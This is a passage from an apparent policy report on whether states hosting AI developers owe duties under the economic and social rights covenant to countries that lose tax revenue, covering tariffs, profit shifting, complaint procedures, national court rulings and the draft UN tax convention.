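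Many similar findings could eventually change what a treaty means, but only if states accept them. The International Law Commission, a UN body that develops and codifies international law, concluded in 2018 that a state's silence should not be presumed to mean that it accepts a treaty body's interpretation. When Switzerland said that bank secrecy was over, it neither accepted nor denied a duty toward women abroad. The recommendations show that three committees broadly agree, but they are much weaker evidence of what governments think the law is.

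Such warnings may still affect a later dispute about what a state knew. The Committee ties responsibility for harm abroad to whether the state could have foreseen it. A government that has twice been warned about its corporate tax rules and asked to study them would find it difficult to claim that it could not have foreseen the loss.

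## What do the home states of AI developers owe?

Most of the states where AI companies are based or book their profits have joined the Covenant, but the United States, the most important of them, has not. Its tariff threats against countries with digital services taxes are also the hardest conduct to defend under human rights law. A home state that taxes its own AI companies and keeps the revenue probably breaches no obligation, though it may owe poorer countries some help.

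### Which states the Covenant binds

The Dutch government keeps a list of the parties to this United Nations treaty. The last column below gives their status as of July 2026.

| State | Connection with AI or technology profits | Covenant |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Signed in 1977, never ratified |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Ratified in 2001 |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, which has an American owner | Ratified in 1976 |
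| France | Mistral | Joined in 1980 |
| Canada | Cohere | Joined in 1976 |
| Ireland | European subsidiaries of American companies | Ratified in 1989 |
| Netherlands | Holding companies | Ratified in 1978 |
| Luxembourg | Holding companies and tax rulings | Ratified in 1983 |
| Singapore | Asian regional headquarters | Neither signed nor ratified |

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have both invested heavily in AI, are not on the list. Neither is Singapore, whose entry is blank in a 2021 status table from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law. But Singapore has joined the conventions on women's and children's rights, so the committees that questioned Switzerland and Ireland about tax can question Singapore too.

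Britain's obligations extend beyond its own tax system. The Covenant has applied to Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man since 1976, when Britain became bound. Britain often says that these territories set their own taxes, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its internal law to excuse breaching a treaty.

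### What binds the United States instead

President Carter sent the Covenant to the Senate in 1978, and the Senate has never voted on it. American governments have generally treated economic and social rights as policy goals. In March 2017 the United States voted against a Human Rights Council resolution on the right to food. It said it did not treat the right as an enforceable obligation or accept that the right created duties toward people abroad.

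The American position on digital taxes is blunter. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump wrote that foreign governments were taking revenue from American technology companies and that this revenue should benefit Americans. The United States left the UN tax talks the same month.

Five other sources of law might still bind the home state. The broadest is the UN Charter. In articles 55 and 56, every UN member pledges to act, jointly and separately, to promote higher living standards, full employment and respect for human rights. The pledge has some legal force, since the International Court of Justice found in 1971 that South Africa's racial policies in Namibia flagrantly violated the Charter's purposes. But a deliberate system of racial segregation is a much clearer case than a tax rule, and the Charter does not specify how much a state must do for people in other countries.

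The United States signed the Covenant in 1977, but the signature adds little to its obligations. Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before deciding whether to ratify. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. In 2002 it ended its obligations as a signatory of the International Criminal Court's statute by announcing that it would not ratify, but it has made no such announcement about the Covenant. Still, article 18 forbids only acts that would make the treaty pointless, and a tariff on Kenyan goods would not stop the United States from later joining the Covenant and carrying it out.

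Customary law binds states even if they haven't signed a treaty, but only where states generally follow a rule because they believe the law requires it. Few states behave as if they owed schools or clinics to people in other countries, and the United States openly denies having such a duty. The rule against letting one's territory be used to damage another state is firmly established, but no court has applied it to lost tax revenue.

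The human rights treaties that the United States has ratified are of little use here. The convention against racial discrimination covers health, education and social security, but only where people suffer discrimination. The American Declaration of 1948 includes rights to health, education and work. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights applies it to the United States, but the US government regards it as non-binding.

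The most precise American obligations are in trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to maximum tariffs on particular goods, and a new 100 per cent tariff would exceed most of the American limits. It would therefore breach American commitments to trading partners, regardless of its effect on schools or clinics.

### Four kinds of conduct

The next table shows how claims against a party to the Covenant would probably fare, from strongest to weakest, if the Committee's reading of duties abroad is correct.

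| Conduct of the home state | Duty not to harm | Duty to regulate companies | Duty to assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes countries that tax digital companies | Breach, if they need the tax for basic services | Not relevant | Works against it |
| Has rules that help companies shift profit | Breach likely for secrecy, doubtful for low rates | Breach, if it ignores known abuse | Should at least share tax information |
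| Blocks fairer rules in negotiations | Hard to show | Not relevant | Breach only if it refuses to cooperate at all |
| Taxes its own companies and keeps the revenue | No breach | No breach, if the companies hide nothing | Owes some help, but no fixed amount |

### Punishing countries that tax digital companies

Suppose a poor country raises $12 million a year from a levy on foreign digital services, as Kenya did, and sells a hypothetical $600 million of clothing a year to the companies' home state. If that state imposed a 100 per cent tariff and sales fell by only a tenth, the country would lose $60 million in exports, five times what the levy raises. Its finance minister would probably drop the levy as soon as the home state threatened the tariff.

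A home state's threat against another government's tax policy comes closest to the obstruction that General Comment 24 forbids, because it targets that policy directly. A claim of obstruction would be easier to prove for a country already struggling to pay teachers than for Britain or France.

It would also be easier if the country had few other taxes to turn to. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme required Kenya to meet revenue targets between 2021 and 2025. Alfredo Akeyo, who lives in Mathare, told Human Rights Watch that he sometimes could not send his children to school after a new fuel tax pushed up transport fares in 2023. A home state that supported such targets at the IMF, and then threatened Kenya for taxing foreign companies, would be pushing it to tax people like Akeyo instead.

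The United States would first answer that it never joined the Covenant. It could add that digital services taxes single out American companies and that no country has a right to sell its goods in America. The International Court of Justice gave this last argument some support in 1986. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and then banned trade with it. The Court did not consider these measures a breach of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although it found that the trade ban breached the two countries' friendship treaty.

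That judgment makes a claim under general international law difficult, but it doesn't make every tariff lawful. A state may sometimes break an obligation in response to another state's breach. According to the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, such a countermeasure must be proportionate and must not affect obligations that protect fundamental human rights. A tariff of 100 per cent on all a country's goods looks disproportionate to a tax of 2 or 3 per cent on some digital sales. The United States would also have to show that the digital tax was illegal.

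A host state threatened by the United States would therefore do better to rely on trade law. If France or China made the same threat, the host state could also invoke the Covenant.

### Hosting rules that help companies shift profit

Most states accused of helping companies shift profit are parties to the Covenant, so they cannot use the United States' main defence, which is that it is not a party. The AI company often has its headquarters elsewhere. For example, an American developer could sell through a British subsidiary that pays a sister company in a low-tax country for the right to use the model.

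In the earlier subsidiary example, the British company paid £3.68 million for that right and had only £20,000 of profit left. Suppose a fair price would have been £2.7 million. Britain should then have received £250,000 in tax instead of £5,000. If the low-tax country had approved the inflated price in a secret ruling, it would have helped hide £245,000 that Britain was already entitled to collect.

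That would probably breach the duty not to harm. The duty to regulate is also relevant. In its 2025 statement, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote that states "must" require banks and professional service providers to take measures against cross-border tax evasion and tax fraud, while it used "should" for most of its other tax advice. The requirement would cover an accounting firm that designed a fraudulent scheme for an AI company, though perhaps not one that gave aggressive but lawful advice.

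The Committee also cited seven of its country reviews for the view that states must combat tax evasion and avoidance at home and abroad. The reviews cover Kenya, Honduras, the United Kingdom, the Dominican Republic, Bangladesh, Spain and South Africa. Only the United Kingdom is a major offshore centre, so the reviews are better evidence of what states should do about their own tax losses than of what a tax haven owes other countries.

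A state with a low tax rate has a reasonable defence if its rules are public. It can say that it needs investment to pay for its own people's rights, that the company set the price, and that Britain could have challenged that price. None of this would excuse a secret ruling, because Britain cannot challenge a price it does not know about.

Figures on technology companies suggest that the sums are large, but do not show how much of the money is shifted. According to a 2025 analysis cited by Human Rights Watch, six American technology giants earned nearly half of their $11 trillion in revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024, but only 30 per cent of their reported taxes went to foreign governments, disproportionately those of tax havens. Part of the gap probably comes from profit shifting, and part exists because the companies do much of their research in the United States and, under ordinary tax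 treaties, can sell abroad without owing tax there.

The claim against low-tax states therefore does not cover AI subscriptions that British firms buy directly from California.

### Blocking fairer rules

A home state could agree to share its tax revenue without making the AI company pay more. The United States would collect £210,000 on the £1 million of profit from the subscription, at its 21 per cent rate. If it let Britain tax the subscription fee at 3 per cent, the rate suggested in the UN's model treaty, Britain would receive £120,000. The United States could subtract that from the company's American tax bill and still collect £90,000.

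Every pound Britain gained would come from the American treasury, which explains why home states resist. The duty not to harm is hard to apply here, because a vote against the change takes away nothing Britain already had.

The duty to cooperate is a better basis for the claim. The Committee wants states to negotiate in good faith. In a 1969 judgment on a North Sea dispute, the International Court of Justice said this requires meaningful negotiations, which are impossible if a state insists on its own position without considering any change. A home state that accepted source taxation in principle but wanted a lower rate would meet this standard, while one that rejected every form of source taxation at any rate might not.

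A home state can reply that a duty to negotiate does not oblige it to agree. In 2018 the International Court of Justice held that decades of talks with Bolivia about access to the Pacific had not even obliged Chile to keep negotiating. Parties to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights have at least promised "international assistance and co-operation", but they can cooperate in many ways without giving up tax.

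The United Kingdom and Canada, both parties, voted in 2024 against the mandate for negotiating the UN tax convention. That vote alone would be weak evidence of a breach, because both countries supported tax negotiations through the OECD. The case would be stronger against a state that opposed reform in every forum or pressured other governments not to agree among themselves.

### Taxing AI companies and keeping the money

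When the United States taxes an American AI company, it does what the Committee recommends. If the United States stopped taxing the £1 million of profit, Britain would gain nothing, because the treaty would still prevent Britain from taxing that profit.

The home state educated many of the researchers, funded some of the science and maintains the courts that protect the company's contracts. These contributions also justify giving it a share of the tax, though not necessarily all of it, because the profit depends on customers and public services in the host state too.

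Only the duty to assist remains. Article 2(1) links international assistance to the "maximum" of a state's available resources, so a home state that becomes much richer through AI should be able to help more.

The Committee's usual benchmark for aid, 0.7 per cent of gross national product, would produce very little here. If the £1 million of profit added the same amount to American national income, the target would call for another £7,000 in aid for all poor countries together. Britain would receive none of it, and the dismissed agents in Manila might benefit from only a small fraction. Meeting the target would be generous by current American standards, but it wouldn't come close to replacing the lost wage taxes.

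Many countries could use financial help from the home states of AI developers. The IMF considers tax revenue of 15 per cent of GDP the "tipping point" for funding essential services, and 71 governments collect less than that, according to Human Rights Watch. But their need does not show that any particular home state has to meet it.

### A share in the benefits of science

Article 15(1)(b) of the Covenant may offer another basis for a claim, because it recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". States must also take steps to spread science, and they recognise the value of international scientific cooperation (treaty text at lagen.nu, *Konventionen om ekonomiska, sociala och kulturella rättigheter (ICESCR)*).

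In General Comment No. 25 (2020), which interprets this right, the Committee warned that AI could increase unemployment and inequality. It also wanted richer countries to share the benefits of science, particularly with developing countries. But its examples of benefits were things like vaccines and technical instruments. On that reading, the British firm already enjoys the benefits of AI because it can use the service. The right would support cheap access to AI in poor countries better than a claim to the developers' profits.

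Proponents of a data tax try to turn a right of access to science into a claim to money. AI companies rely on the work of generations of scientists, much of it publicly funded, and on data that ordinary people produced. If science is a common inheritance, a company that profits from it should pay something like rent. The right to science also includes protection from harmful uses of science, and a data tax could discourage companies from collecting too much data.

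Omri Marian, an American tax scholar, proposes basing such a tax on the volume of data a company collects, stores and processes, whether or not it makes a profit. This would avoid disputes over where profit arises, but data volume is a poor measure of value. An hour of high-definition video uses roughly 80 times as much data as an hour-long phone call, so a video service could owe far more than an AI call centre with the same profit.

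The tax could also benefit the wrong countries. Data is easiest to tax where it passes through cables and data centres, and Yariv Brauner, another tax scholar, points out that the countries with the most infrastructure would then collect the most. Many of them are the home states of AI developers. A fairer version would need an international agreement on how to divide the revenue, so the problem of getting home states to agree would remain.

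Unlike ordinary tax rules, this argument could give the Philippines grounds to ask for a share of AI revenue when it has no customer or seller to tax. If a company trained its AI on recordings of calls handled by agents in Manila, those agents helped create the product that replaced them. The government would first need evidence that the company had used the recordings, and the outsourcing contract might already give the client all rights to them.

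Article 15 also protects the interests of authors, but the Committee's General Comment No. 17 (2005) limits that protection to human creators, so an AI company's ownership of a model is not itself a human right. Neither general comment mentions a tax on data, however. The right to science gives states a good reason to share AI more widely, but a duty to share the tax on it would need much clearer support.

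### Would the developers' own plans help people abroad?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published ideas for sharing AI income, and most of these ideas would pay people in the home state. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give "every citizen" a stake in growth from AI, according to the proposal as quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI did not decide how to pay for the fund, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

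Gardels also cites a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to tax companies above a certain value at 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years. Foreign shareholders would lose part of their holdings too, so if the fund paid only Americans, a British pension fund would help finance those payments. A host state would then lose wage taxes to automation, and its residents would lose some of their savings to the home state's citizens.

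Senator Sanders's share tax, which he introduced on 18 June 2026 as the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, raises a similar problem. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes it as a way to give the public, meaning the American public, an ownership stake and a voice in the country's largest AI companies.

OpenAI also suggested relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on profits and capital gains, including a tax on automated labour. That suits a home state much better than a host state. In Britain, income tax and national insurance provide almost half of tax receipts and corporation tax about 11 per cent, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. To replace a tenth of its income tax and national insurance receipts, Britain would have to raise over 40 per cent more from corporation tax, and it still couldn't tax the profit in the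 £4 million subscription.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for three levels of unemployment in the United States. Even at the mildest level, it would give "every American" a financial stake through investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies. For the worst level, Anthropic lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, without yet recommending any of them. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share".

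The framework notes that only 52 per cent of the world's population has any social protection and urges countries to prepare their benefit and tax systems for a shock, but it does not propose sending American revenue abroad. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the framework focuses on the United States because Anthropic is an American company, and that its principles "are intended to be global". On the same page, Anthropic promises $200 million for economic research and $150 million for a fellowship programme serving communities "across America".

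A host state could adopt one of the listed ideas, taxing AI use according to revenue, without American help. But the tax would closely resemble a digital services tax, so the state would risk the tariffs that the United States has threatened.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further on international cooperation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay with the same title as the company's page. He calls for a coalition of democracies that would share AI's benefits through trade and regulation and coordinate economic support during employment crises. He also wants coordination to bring those benefits to developing countries, for example through faster approval of new medicines. That would fit the right to science well, but he does not suggest sharing tax revenue, and each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

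Anthropic's earlier *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) included the idea that would help host states most, a proposal by the tax scholar David Gamage to treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one business and tax it according to where its customers are. If an AI company made $10 billion in profit worldwide and 5 per cent of its sales in Britain, Britain could tax $500 million of that profit, raising $125 million at its 25 per cent rate. The Philippines would gain only from sales to Filipino customers, and would get nothing for jobs in Manila that were replaced by software in Britain. Anthropic listed the proposal as one of several that deserved study and said they did not necessarily represent its own positions.

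Human Rights Watch warns that if the debate about taxing AI stays focused on the United States and other rich countries, it will leave out governments that current tax rules already disadvantage. Even a generous fund for American citizens would not help Kenya collect tax from foreign companies.

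## Who could enforce these duties, and what would have to be proved?

If Britain or the Philippines lost tax revenue to American AI companies, no human rights court or committee could order the United States to make up the loss. A claim against a home state would also need evidence that its tax policy affected a particular person's schooling or medical treatment, and such evidence would rarely exist. The duties are easier to enforce against the host state. National courts have cancelled pension cuts and taxes, and 31 states let people complain to the Committee, although Britain, Kenya and the Philippines do not.

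### Complaints to the Committee

The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2008), in force since 2013, lets individuals and groups complain to the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights about a state that has joined the Protocol. They must normally try that state's own courts first. By February 2026, 31 of the Covenant's 173 parties had joined the Protocol, only two more than in September 2024 (UN Geneva, *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Holds Annual Meeting with States*, 2026). In 2025, the Committee's chair, Craciunean-Tatu, told the UN's Economic and Social Council that the numbers had "stagnated" (*Introduction of the report of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural*, 2025).

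Among the main states where AI companies are based or book their profits, only France and Luxembourg have joined the Protocol, according to Verdragenbank's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a Dutch government list. Ireland and the Netherlands have signed the Protocol but not ratified it. Canada and China have joined the Covenant but not the Protocol. The United States and Singapore would have to join the Covenant before they could ratify the Protocol.

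In 2025 the Committee asked Britain to join, as recorded in the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *ICESCR concluding observations 2025, paragraph 64*. For now, the dismissed call-centre staff would have to rely on British courts, which cannot apply the Covenant directly because Parliament has never made it part of British law.

Under article 8(4) of the Protocol, the Committee considers whether the state's steps were reasonable, and must bear in mind that a state can choose from "a range of possible policy measures". Suppose France closed a training programme for displaced workers and left AI profits untaxed. To win, a worker would have to show that France had acted unreasonably, for example by never considering other ways to pay for the programme. Showing that a tax on AI would have been the better policy would not be enough.

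If the Committee finds a violation, it sends the state its views and recommendations. The state must give them "due consideration" and reply within six months, but the Protocol does not oblige it to follow them.

The Committee had received almost 400 complaints by February 2026, according to UN Geneva. Of its 236 final decisions, 180 discontinued a case and only 25 settled whether a state had violated the Covenant, with a violation found in 22. All the complaints it examined that month were about housing, and the 42 it decided concerned Spain or Italy, according to the United Nations' *Closing of session* (2026). As the Ben Djazia case showed, a housing complaint can lead the Committee to examine how a state uses public resources. A complaint about uncollected tax would take it much further into budget policy.

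### A complaint from another country

A complainant must be "under the jurisdiction" of the state she accuses. Suppose a secret tax ruling in Luxembourg helped an AI company hide income that Kenya was entitled to tax, and a mother in Nairobi blamed the lost revenue for the lack of a local school. Luxembourg has joined the Protocol, but she does not live there, so she may not be under its jurisdiction.

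In *Are Extra-Territorial Obligations Reviewable Under the Optional Protocol to the ICESCR*, Courtis and Sepúlveda (2009) conclude that she would have to prove that Luxembourg's jurisdiction extended to her. They consider this condition unjustified because the Covenant contains no such limit. CETIM's *Comments to the Draft optional Protocol to the ICESCR* had made the same objection during the drafting. Governments kept the condition anyway, either because they preferred familiar wording or because, as Courtis and Sepúlveda suggest, they feared "opening up unprecedented possibilities".

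The Committee could follow the *Sacchi* decision on greenhouse gas emissions and reason that Luxembourg controlled the ruling that caused the harm. Even then, the mother would normally have to go through Luxembourg's courts first, which the children in *Sacchi* had not done with the courts of the states they complained against.

The Protocol has two other procedures, and neither requires the victim to be under the accused state's jurisdiction. Under article 10, one state can complain about another. Under article 11, the Committee can open a confidential inquiry if anyone, including a campaign group, gives it reliable information about "grave or systematic" violations. An inquiry would suit a tax case better than an individual complaint, because the Committee could examine the harm to a whole population.

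But states have to accept each of these procedures separately, and one state can bring a complaint against another only if both have accepted the procedure for doing so. Verdragenbank lists declarations from five states: Belgium, El Salvador, Finland, Portugal and San Marino. Finland could therefore bring a complaint against Belgium, but Kenya could not bring one against Luxembourg, and the Committee could not open an inquiry into Luxembourg's rulings.

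Governments also have diplomatic reasons not to accuse each other. When Courtis and Sepúlveda wrote in 2009, no state had used the similar procedure under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A country that relies on a home state for aid or export sales would take a considerable risk for a recommendation that the home state could ignore.

### What national courts have ordered

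Latvia's parliament voted in June 2009 to cut old-age pensions until the end of 2012, by 10 per cent, or by 70 per cent for pensioners who were still working. The Constitutional Court of Latvia's *Judgment* (2009) records parliament's defence that output had fallen by 19.6 per cent in a year and that the balance of the social insurance budget had shrunk from 951 million to 154 million lats in seven months. The government had also promised the European Commission and the IMF that it would reduce its deficit. Opponents replied that the government could collect existing taxes better, raise new ones or cut other spending.

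The court struck down both cuts that December, citing the Latvian constitution and article 9 of the Covenant, which covers social security. According to Social Protection and Human Rights' *Protecting pensions against austerity measures in Latvia*, the court found that parliament had not considered less restrictive alternatives, given pensioners enough time to adjust, or planned to compensate them later. The US Embassy in Riga's *Latvia* (2009) reports that the court accepted that a state may reduce pensions, so it might have upheld a better-prepared cut.

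The judges ordered the deductions to stop but left parliament to set up a procedure for repaying pensioners, according to the International Commission of Jurists. ESCR-Net adds that parliament had until March 2010 to produce a plan. The court also rejected the lenders' conditions as a defence, because they "cannot replace the rights established by the Constitution". A court taking this approach would probably not accept a tax treaty as a complete defence either. A host state like the one in the EU model would have a weaker case than Latvia, because its economy would be growing.

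In July 2012 Portugal's Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not suspend the holiday and Christmas payments of public employees and pensioners, because this put an unfair share of the burden on people paid by the state. But it let the government keep the savings for 2012, since the budget year was well under way. The court struck down further austerity measures in 2013 and 2014, and left the government to find the money elsewhere.

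Colombia's Constitutional Court has reviewed a tax as well as spending cuts. Congress had decided to charge 2 per cent VAT from 2005 on previously exempt goods and services such as bread, milk, medicines, schoolbooks and public transport, according to LatinNews' *Tracking trends* (2003). The court struck this down in *Sentencia C-776/03* (2003) because Congress had not debated it properly and because it was unfair to people with barely enough to live on. It left Congress free to withdraw tax benefits. It also rejected a procedural challenge to the whole tax law, as Castro Arango explains in *Avances jurisprudenciales con la sentencia C-776 de 2003*.

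The Constitutional Court of Colombia (2014) later limited that decision, holding that the duty to tax progressively, so that people with more pay a larger share, applies to the tax system as a whole and not to each tax. It also counted a partial refund in favour of the VAT rules it was reviewing. A host state that raised its consumption tax to make up for lost AI income could therefore defend the increase more easily if it gave refunds to poor households.

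None of these courts ordered a government to introduce a new tax. In a ruling on public employees' pay, the Constitutional Court of Colombia (2003) said it could not replace the political bodies responsible for economic policy, but it would not accept a pay limit that clearly threatened employees' basic subsistence. A court that cancels a cut therefore makes the government find the money but usually lets it choose the source.

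Courts can also take revenue away. In 2026 Colombia's court struck down taxes introduced by emergency decree, because the state of emergency was invalid, and ordered refunds of the tax collected over about a month (RegFollower, 2026). A host state that rushed through a levy on AI companies by decree could lose it in the same way.

A national court can cancel a tax treaty. In 2019 Kenya's High Court declared the country's treaty with Mauritius void after a campaign group challenged it. But the court did so because the government had not laid the treaty before parliament as the law required, and the two governments soon signed a replacement.

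### What a claimant would have to prove

The Latvian pensioners could point to a law that reduced their pensions, and parliament had to defend it. They did not have to prove why the state was short of money. A person who blamed a home state for a missing school or operation would have to prove much more: that AI had reduced the host state's revenue, that the home state had caused part of the loss, that the host state would have spent the money on the service she needed, and that the home state had a better option.

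A claimant would first have difficulty proving that AI caused the loss. Even Centrica's 1,300 job cuts have several possible explanations, and a country's tax revenue also depends on growth, migration and tax rates. In the EU model, the state collects slightly more tax than before even when foreigners own the new machines. The claimant would therefore have to measure the loss against what the state could have collected under source taxation, which can only be estimated with a model.

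She would then need to identify something the home state did. A public tariff threat followed by the repeal of a tax would be fairly strong evidence. An ordinary tax treaty would be much weaker evidence, because her own government had signed it too. A secret ruling might be the clearest wrong and the hardest to prove, because the home state would have the documents.

In a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where direct evidence would be found. A claimant could argue for the same approach when a home state keeps its tax rulings secret, but she would still need a court willing to hear the case.

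Tax revenue normally goes into a general budget, so it is hard to show what any lost amount would have paid for. Suppose a host state collects €100 million less than it expected:

- Economists attribute 40 to 60 per cent of the shortfall to AI, or €40 million to €60 million.
- A secret ruling in the home state explains a quarter of that, or €10 million to €15 million.
- The host state usually spends 15 per cent of its revenue on hospitals, so they lose €1.5 million to €2.25 million.
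- At €5,000 each, that money would have paid for 300 to 450 operations.

If 30,000 waiting patients were equally likely to get one of those operations, each had a 1 to 1.5 per cent chance. On these assumptions, the ruling almost certainly deprived some people of treatment, but no patient could show that she was one of them.

The last point, that the home state had a better option, might be easier to prove. The home state could have disclosed the ruling to the host state at little cost. A better tax treaty is a less obvious alternative because it would cost the home state revenue.

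The evidence would be strongest if the host state had reserved a tax for a particular service. Suppose a poor country's law says that a levy on foreign digital companies must pay for 2,000 teachers. The companies' home state threatens tariffs, the government repeals the levy, citing the threat, and the teachers lose their jobs. A pupil who brought a case would not have to prove how much work AI had displaced, because the levy was already raising money. But she would have nowhere to bring the case if the home state was the United States.

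### Estimating the harm to a population

Statistical models can supply some of the missing evidence for whole populations, though not for individuals. Researchers at the universities of St Andrews and Leicester developed one such model, Government Revenue and Development Estimations (GRADE). It uses data from many countries to estimate how changes in government revenue per person affect access to water, sanitation and schools, and the survival of children and mothers. It accounts for the quality of government and for the fact that extra money achieves little once nearly everyone has a service.

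The model assumes that extra revenue would have roughly the effect that revenue has had in the past. It relies on this average rather than on evidence of what a given government would have done, and it does not trace a particular tax payment to a particular clinic. That is reasonable for estimating the scale of a problem, but a given government may differ from the average. For example, one that spent its last increase in revenue on the army might do the same with the next.

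Separating the effect of public revenue from that of household wealth is also hard. Countries that collect more tax per person tend to have richer households, which can afford better food and private medicine. If a model does not fully separate these effects, its estimate of the lives saved by public revenue will include some that private income saved.

Two of GRADE's developers, Stephen Hall and Bernadette O'Hare, advised on the methods of Tax Justice Network's *Tax Justice & Human Rights* (2021). The report estimated that tax abuse at its 2020 level would lead to the deaths of 600,000 children and 73,000 mothers worldwide over ten years. The figure for children is about 60,000 a year, compared with roughly five million deaths of children under five in 2020. That figure depends on the estimate of lost tax and the assumption that governments would have used the money about as well as in the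 past.

In 2026 Tax Justice Network estimated that countries lose $492 billion a year in tax to cross-border abuse. For companies, it compares where multinationals report their profits with where they have real activity, such as staff and sales. If a tax haven has much more profit than its activity would explain, the network treats the excess as profit shifted from elsewhere. It can then estimate how much tax each country loses and how much it causes others to lose.

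The main objection is that a mismatch between profit and activity does not prove abuse. A company may report a large profit in a country with few staff because it owns a valuable patent there. The result also depends on how the method weights staff, sales and other activity. The total is better evidence that profit shifting is a large problem than that a particular state broke the law.

The estimate may be too low for AI subscriptions because it relies on company reports that generally record a sale in the seller's country, not the customer's. If a company in California sells an AI service directly to a British firm, the sale, the staff and the profit all appear in the United States, so the method finds no mismatch. A claimant trying to prove Britain's loss would need sales figures by customer location, which AI companies rarely publish in enough detail.

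### Whether duties without a court change anything

One view is that these duties matter mainly in politics and negotiation, where nobody has to prove which patient missed an operation. Amnesty International's *What's Tax Got to Do with It* (2024), a guide for campaigners, turns the duties into questions such as who bears the burden of tax, who hides from paying it and whether the state uses its tax base to raise the maximum available resources. A member of parliament could ask the same questions before voting on a treaty that gives up the right to tax AI income.

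The duties may also strengthen a poor country's position in treaty talks. If it can show what the current terms cost its schools, the home state has to justify those terms as well as protect its own revenue. Tax Justice Network argues that the Committee's 2025 tax statement and similar documents give governments more concrete guidance on what human rights require of fiscal policy.

The opposing view is that governments ignore duties nobody can enforce. Canada dropped its digital services tax soon after President Trump broke off trade talks, whereas Switzerland had still not shown the women's rights committee an assessment of its tax rules six years after the committee first asked for one. Many states do not take part in the reviews. According to the United Nations, 21 parties to the Covenant had never submitted their first report as of February 2026, and 15 of those reports were more than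 ten years late. The Committee lost over 30 per cent of its meeting time in 2025 because the UN was short of money.

The Committee could also lose support if it interprets the Covenant more broadly. At its meeting with states in February 2026, one speaker objected to general comments that interpret the Covenant "in an expansive manner", according to UN Geneva. A government that already doubts the Committee's authority is unlikely to change a tax treaty just because the Committee has recognised a new duty.

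The sceptics have the better evidence so far on home states, but they are too pessimistic about host states, where a national court can turn a vague international duty into an order. DW's *No pension cuts* (2009) reported that the Latvian ruling cast doubt on a €7.5 billion bailout. According to Baltic Reports, Prime Minister Valdis Dombrovskis complained, "We will just go bankrupt if we observe all legal norms", but said the government would obey.

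A home state's parliament may be more useful to people abroad than a UN complaint. It could require the government to publish an estimate of what each new tax treaty would cost the other country, building on studies like the Dutch one of 2013, and nobody would have to prove a violation first.

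## Would the UN tax convention give these duties binding form?

The United Nations Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation (the UN tax convention) could require other governments to renegotiate old tax treaties when host states ask, a duty that human rights law does not clearly impose. But governments have not agreed on that duty, and the United States has left the talks. The draft convention refers only to the human rights obligations that states already have, so it would not settle whether those obligations extend to people abroad.

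### A treaty in three parts

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly approved terms of reference for the convention and set up a negotiating committee, as described in EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). The United States withdrew in February 2025 and said it would reject and oppose the outcome, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026).

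A framework convention contains general commitments, sets up institutions, and leaves most of the detailed rules to separate agreements called protocols. Governments are negotiating two protocols alongside the UN tax convention, the first on taxing cross-border services, including digital services, and the second on tax disputes. A state could join the convention alone, but would have to join it before joining a protocol.

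The first complete drafts appeared in July 2026, and a revised draft of the convention followed on 16 November. The revision meets some governments' demands but "leaves several of the most important questions unresolved", according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. The sixth negotiating session opened in Nairobi on 30 November and runs until 10 December. Three more sessions are due in 2027, before the final texts go to the General Assembly that September (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*).

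If negotiators cannot reach consensus on a protocol, they can adopt it by majority vote. In August the official leading the work on services told delegates that a handful of OECD countries were not a majority, and a few European delegates stayed away for part of an afternoon in protest (Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026)). But no state has to ratify the result, so host states could win every vote and still end up with a treaty that few home states had joined.

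### What the human rights principle would change

One of the nine guiding principles in Article 2 of the July draft is that tax cooperation should be in line "with States' obligations under international human rights law". Negotiators copied it from the terms of reference, which the General Assembly had already approved, although not by consensus.

A government that thinks its Covenant duties stop at its borders could sign this without changing its mind. The principle would also cover different treaties for different states. For Kenya it would include the Covenant, but for Singapore, which has not joined the Covenant, it would include only the human rights treaties Singapore has accepted.

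The principle could still affect how governments interpret the rest of the convention. If two states disagreed about whether a division of taxing rights was "fair", the poorer one could argue that the effect on its schools and clinics was relevant. Ordinary tax treaties provide less direct support for that argument.

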